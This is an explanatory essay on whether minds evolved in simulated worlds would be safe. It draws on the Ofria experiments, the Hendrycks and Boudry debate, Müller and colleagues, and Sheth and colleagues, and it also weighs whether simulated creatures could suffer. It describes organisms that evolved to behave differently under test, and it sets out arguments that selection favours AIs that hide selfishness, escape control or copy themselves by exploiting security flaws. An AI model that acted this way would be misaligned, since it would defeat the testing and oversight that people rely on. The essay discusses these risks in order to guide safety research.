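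In one experiment, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers reassigned the objects at random in each generation so that evolution could not build in the answers. Some networks evolved that did very well but had almost no connections and ignored what the objects looked like. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could predict each object from the result of the last one. Randomising the order solved the problem.

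The most worrying case for anyone who plans to test an evolved mind comes from Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the EQU experiment. Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system tested the mutant in isolation and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the system did not remove them.

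Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

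The test removed the fast replicators it could detect and left those it could not, even though these organisms had no wish to deceive anyone. A test for dangerous behaviour in an evolved mind could fail in the same way.

Researchers chose these anecdotes because they were surprising, so they don't show how often such things happen. But Lehman and colleagues think the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution is probably that people select for something other than what they intended. Researchers caught these mistakes because the organisms were simple and something was visibly wrong, but they might not notice similar mistakes in a mind as intelligent as their own.

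### Would evolved minds be selfish?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most successful AIs will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that help them spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend this. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and countries may make it a dominant force in AI development.

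An AI with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the instruction "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better. Even a small advantage compounds over generations. If the first kind starts as one AI in a thousand and leaves 5 per cent more copies per generation than the other, it will make up about 12 per cent of the population after 100 generations and 95 per cent after 200.

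Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of "natural selection". AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but so does dog breeding, and many dogs are gentle and obedient because people did not let aggressive ones breed. We should expect selfishness from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and by that standard today's AIs are domesticated. They may still be dangerous, as some fighting dogs are, but their traits depend on what the breeders want.

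An intelligent AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, and that selfishness could evolve gradually behind a friendly appearance only if the designers failed to counteract it for many generations. Ofria's experiment weakens the first point, because his organisms evolved to behave differently when tested without any motive to hide. It partly supports the second, because Ofria noticed the change and eventually stopped it.

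The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take a view closer to Hendrycks's. In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", they argue that unless people control AI reproduction perfectly, selection will most strongly favour traits that help an AI escape that control, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They also object to the comparison with domestic animals, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, such as thicker wool, but AI developers select for intelligence, which may help an AI deceive people and escape.

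In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people will be able to judge complex AIs only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If an AI fails disastrously in one situation in a million, for instance, 10,000 random tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Their breeding sometimes went wrong too, and some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but an AI might behave differently when someone is testing it, which a potato cannot do.

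Boudry is optimistic mainly because current AIs do not have goals in the way that animals do. Animals have lasting drives and an impulse to preserve themselves because their ancestors survived and reproduced, while a language model has only the narrow targets that people gave it. Even if this argument is right about language models, it does not apply to minds that evolve in a virtual world. Boudry accepts that millions of rounds of selection and reproduction could produce lasting drives and an instinct for self-preservation.

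### Worlds with and without a score

Müller and colleagues distinguish between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, according to the abstract that The Living Library reproduces. People set the selection criteria and control reproduction in breeder scenarios, while selection arises from an open environment in ecosystem scenarios. The two correspond closely to explicit and implicit selection in virtual worlds, respectively.

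The comparison with domestication works best where the programmers use a score, because they can include good behaviour in it. Suppose they breed from the most intelligent 1 per cent of creatures, which average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If they first exclude the more aggressive half of the population, they must breed from the top 2 per cent of the rest to keep the same number of parents. If aggression and intelligence are unrelated, these parents average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so intelligence rises about a tenth more slowly. It would rise more slowly still if the most intelligent creatures were also the most aggressive. In either case, the programmers would be selecting for how peaceful the creatures appear in the test.

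Hendrycks's argument applies more directly to worlds without a score. Tierra's parasites evolved because exploiting a neighbour was an efficient way to reproduce. Selfishness is not inevitable in such a world, since the programs in *Tapes Together Strong* mostly stopped stealing from each other. But even a population that evolved to cooperate would have had no contact with humans, so selection would not have favoured concern for them. Ecoffet and colleagues consider it an open question whether evolved agents would come to share human values. If there are objective moral truths, as moral realists believe, intelligent creatures might discover them by reasoning, but other philosophers deny that such truths exist.

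Designers face a dilemma because human evolution is the best precedent for the virtual worlds in which they have the least influence over the motives of the minds that evolve there.

A compromise would be to let minds evolve freely and tame them afterwards. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, and that people turned wolves into dogs. But they also mention that an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and that cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. Taming would also have to begin before the minds became intelligent enough to see through it.

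Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", that is, if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources. The inhabitants of an implicit-selection world already reproduce this way, but only inside a computer that people can switch off. The danger would be much greater if they could copy themselves to other machines. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which existing AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they did so by exploiting security flaws. Those systems did not evolve this ability, but it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

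The two sides largely agree about what to do. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI, and Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a measurable way to decide when a system is evolvable enough to require such controls.

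### Control against creativity

Strict control might prevent a mind from evolving at all. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The second society will probably make much less progress, but the first may discover and publish better ways to make biological weapons. Open-ended evolution presents a similar choice, and Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know how to get the benefits without the risks.

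They also question whether evolved minds should always pursue what the process selected for. People value love, justice and creativity, and much of this would disappear if everyone tried only to have as many descendants as possible. Most AI safety research aims to keep an AI's goals close to those its designers intended. An open-ended process might produce something good because its creatures came to value things other than what it selected for, but they could just as easily come to value things that people would hate.

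Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, start from the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues, which requires that there always be later products that are harder to predict. They define the risk of a product A, as it appears at time t, as

R(A) = E[h(A) | M]

Here h(A) is the harm that A does, M is what the observer has learned by time t, and E is the average over what remains uncertain. A product is acceptably safe if its risk is below some limit. Suppose the limit is 1, and the observer estimates the risk at 0.2 for the next generation of creatures and 5 for their descendants a million generations later. Approving the next generation is then no reason to approve those descendants, so a safety test at one moment cannot show that a process is safe if it keeps producing new things.

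The unpredictability of an open-ended system is a risk when its products can do serious damage, as a mind with access to the outside world could. A program that composed ever more surprising melodies would also be open-ended and unpredictable, but quite safe.

Sheth and colleagues describe a trade-off among speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They also argue that open-ended systems are hard to rerun, which makes it difficult to find out why something went wrong. The trade-off is plausible, though they illustrate it rather than prove it. Rerunning is less of a problem for a closed virtual world, which programmers can repeat exactly.

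They suggest keeping the system isolated, limiting how much each product may differ from earlier ones, and having monitors that need little compute pass suspicious cases to more capable ones. They also suggest overseers that evolve alongside the system. These might keep up with new behaviour better than fixed rules could, but people would again face the problem of making sure that what evolved was safe, this time for the overseers.

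Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple way to study part of the trade-off. A novelty search would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one in which the robot hits a wall. This is difficult because the search has to identify dangerous behaviour before testing it.

Similar concerns apply to systems that improve their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes "intent drift", in which successive updates move a system away from its intended goals, but cautions that the studies it cites do not by themselves establish such drift. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares blind evolution with evolution directed by intelligent agents. It warns that more capable systems may sooner reach the behaviour a mistaken objective favours, without correcting the mistake. Evolution that uses informed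 mutations instead of random ones would therefore still need a well-chosen score.

### Could the creatures suffer?

Simulated evolution might also harm the simulated creatures. Boudry and Friederich describe high fertility and high mortality as the fuel of natural selection. In many species, most young animals die before they can breed, often from hunger, disease or predators. A virtual world that copied this process closely enough to produce minds might also copy the suffering it causes.

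The run that starts from the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, with a population of 10,000 and 240,000 generations, would involve 2.4 billion lives, not counting extra young that died early. All of these creatures would have brains at least roughly as complex as an ape's. If they could feel pain and lived much like wild animals, their suffering would be a serious moral problem, even if nobody outside the simulation was harmed.

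Whether simulated creatures would feel anything is uncertain. Pain probably evolved in animals because it helps them avoid injury, and selection might produce something similar in simulated creatures for the same reason. But a program can avoid damage without feeling pain, and few people would think that a 45-instruction parasite in Tierra suffers when the reaper removes it. Some philosophers think that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness. Others think that consciousness depends on biology, in which case no simulated animal could feel pain. Researchers could try to evolve minds without settling this question, but how much moral harm they would do depends on the answer.

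Eiben and colleagues say people might come to see evolving robots as a form of life that deserves some protection, because the robots reproduce and are products of evolution. These reasons may explain people's feelings, but they are weak moral arguments, since the parasite programs in Tierra also reproduce and evolve. The capacity to feel seems a much more important reason to protect something.

Behaviour is an unreliable guide to whether a creature can suffer. Language models have learned from human descriptions of pain and can imitate them. A creature that evolved without any human writing could not have copied its cries from people, so its behaviour would be somewhat better evidence. However, selection might favour creatures that looked hurt if looking hurt made others leave them alone. Eiben and colleagues warn that robots could evolve big eyes or appealing sounds that make people reluctant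 to switch them off. People might then protect appealing creatures that feel nothing and neglect unappealing ones that suffer.

Some of the possible suffering would be easy to avoid. In a world with a score, the programmers could choose which creatures become parents and let the rest live out their lives in comfort, or save them to disk instead of deleting them. Short tests would also give creatures less time to suffer. These measures are harder to use in a world with implicit selection, where hunger and predators may drive evolution.

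Hendrycks recommends avoiding AIs that can suffer, and not giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to control which AIs spread. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Either policy would be hard to apply to simulated evolution, because a capacity for pain might appear in an evolving population without anyone designing it. The programmers would have to decide in advance how complex a creature's brain could become before they stopped the run, and nobody yet knows where to set that limit.
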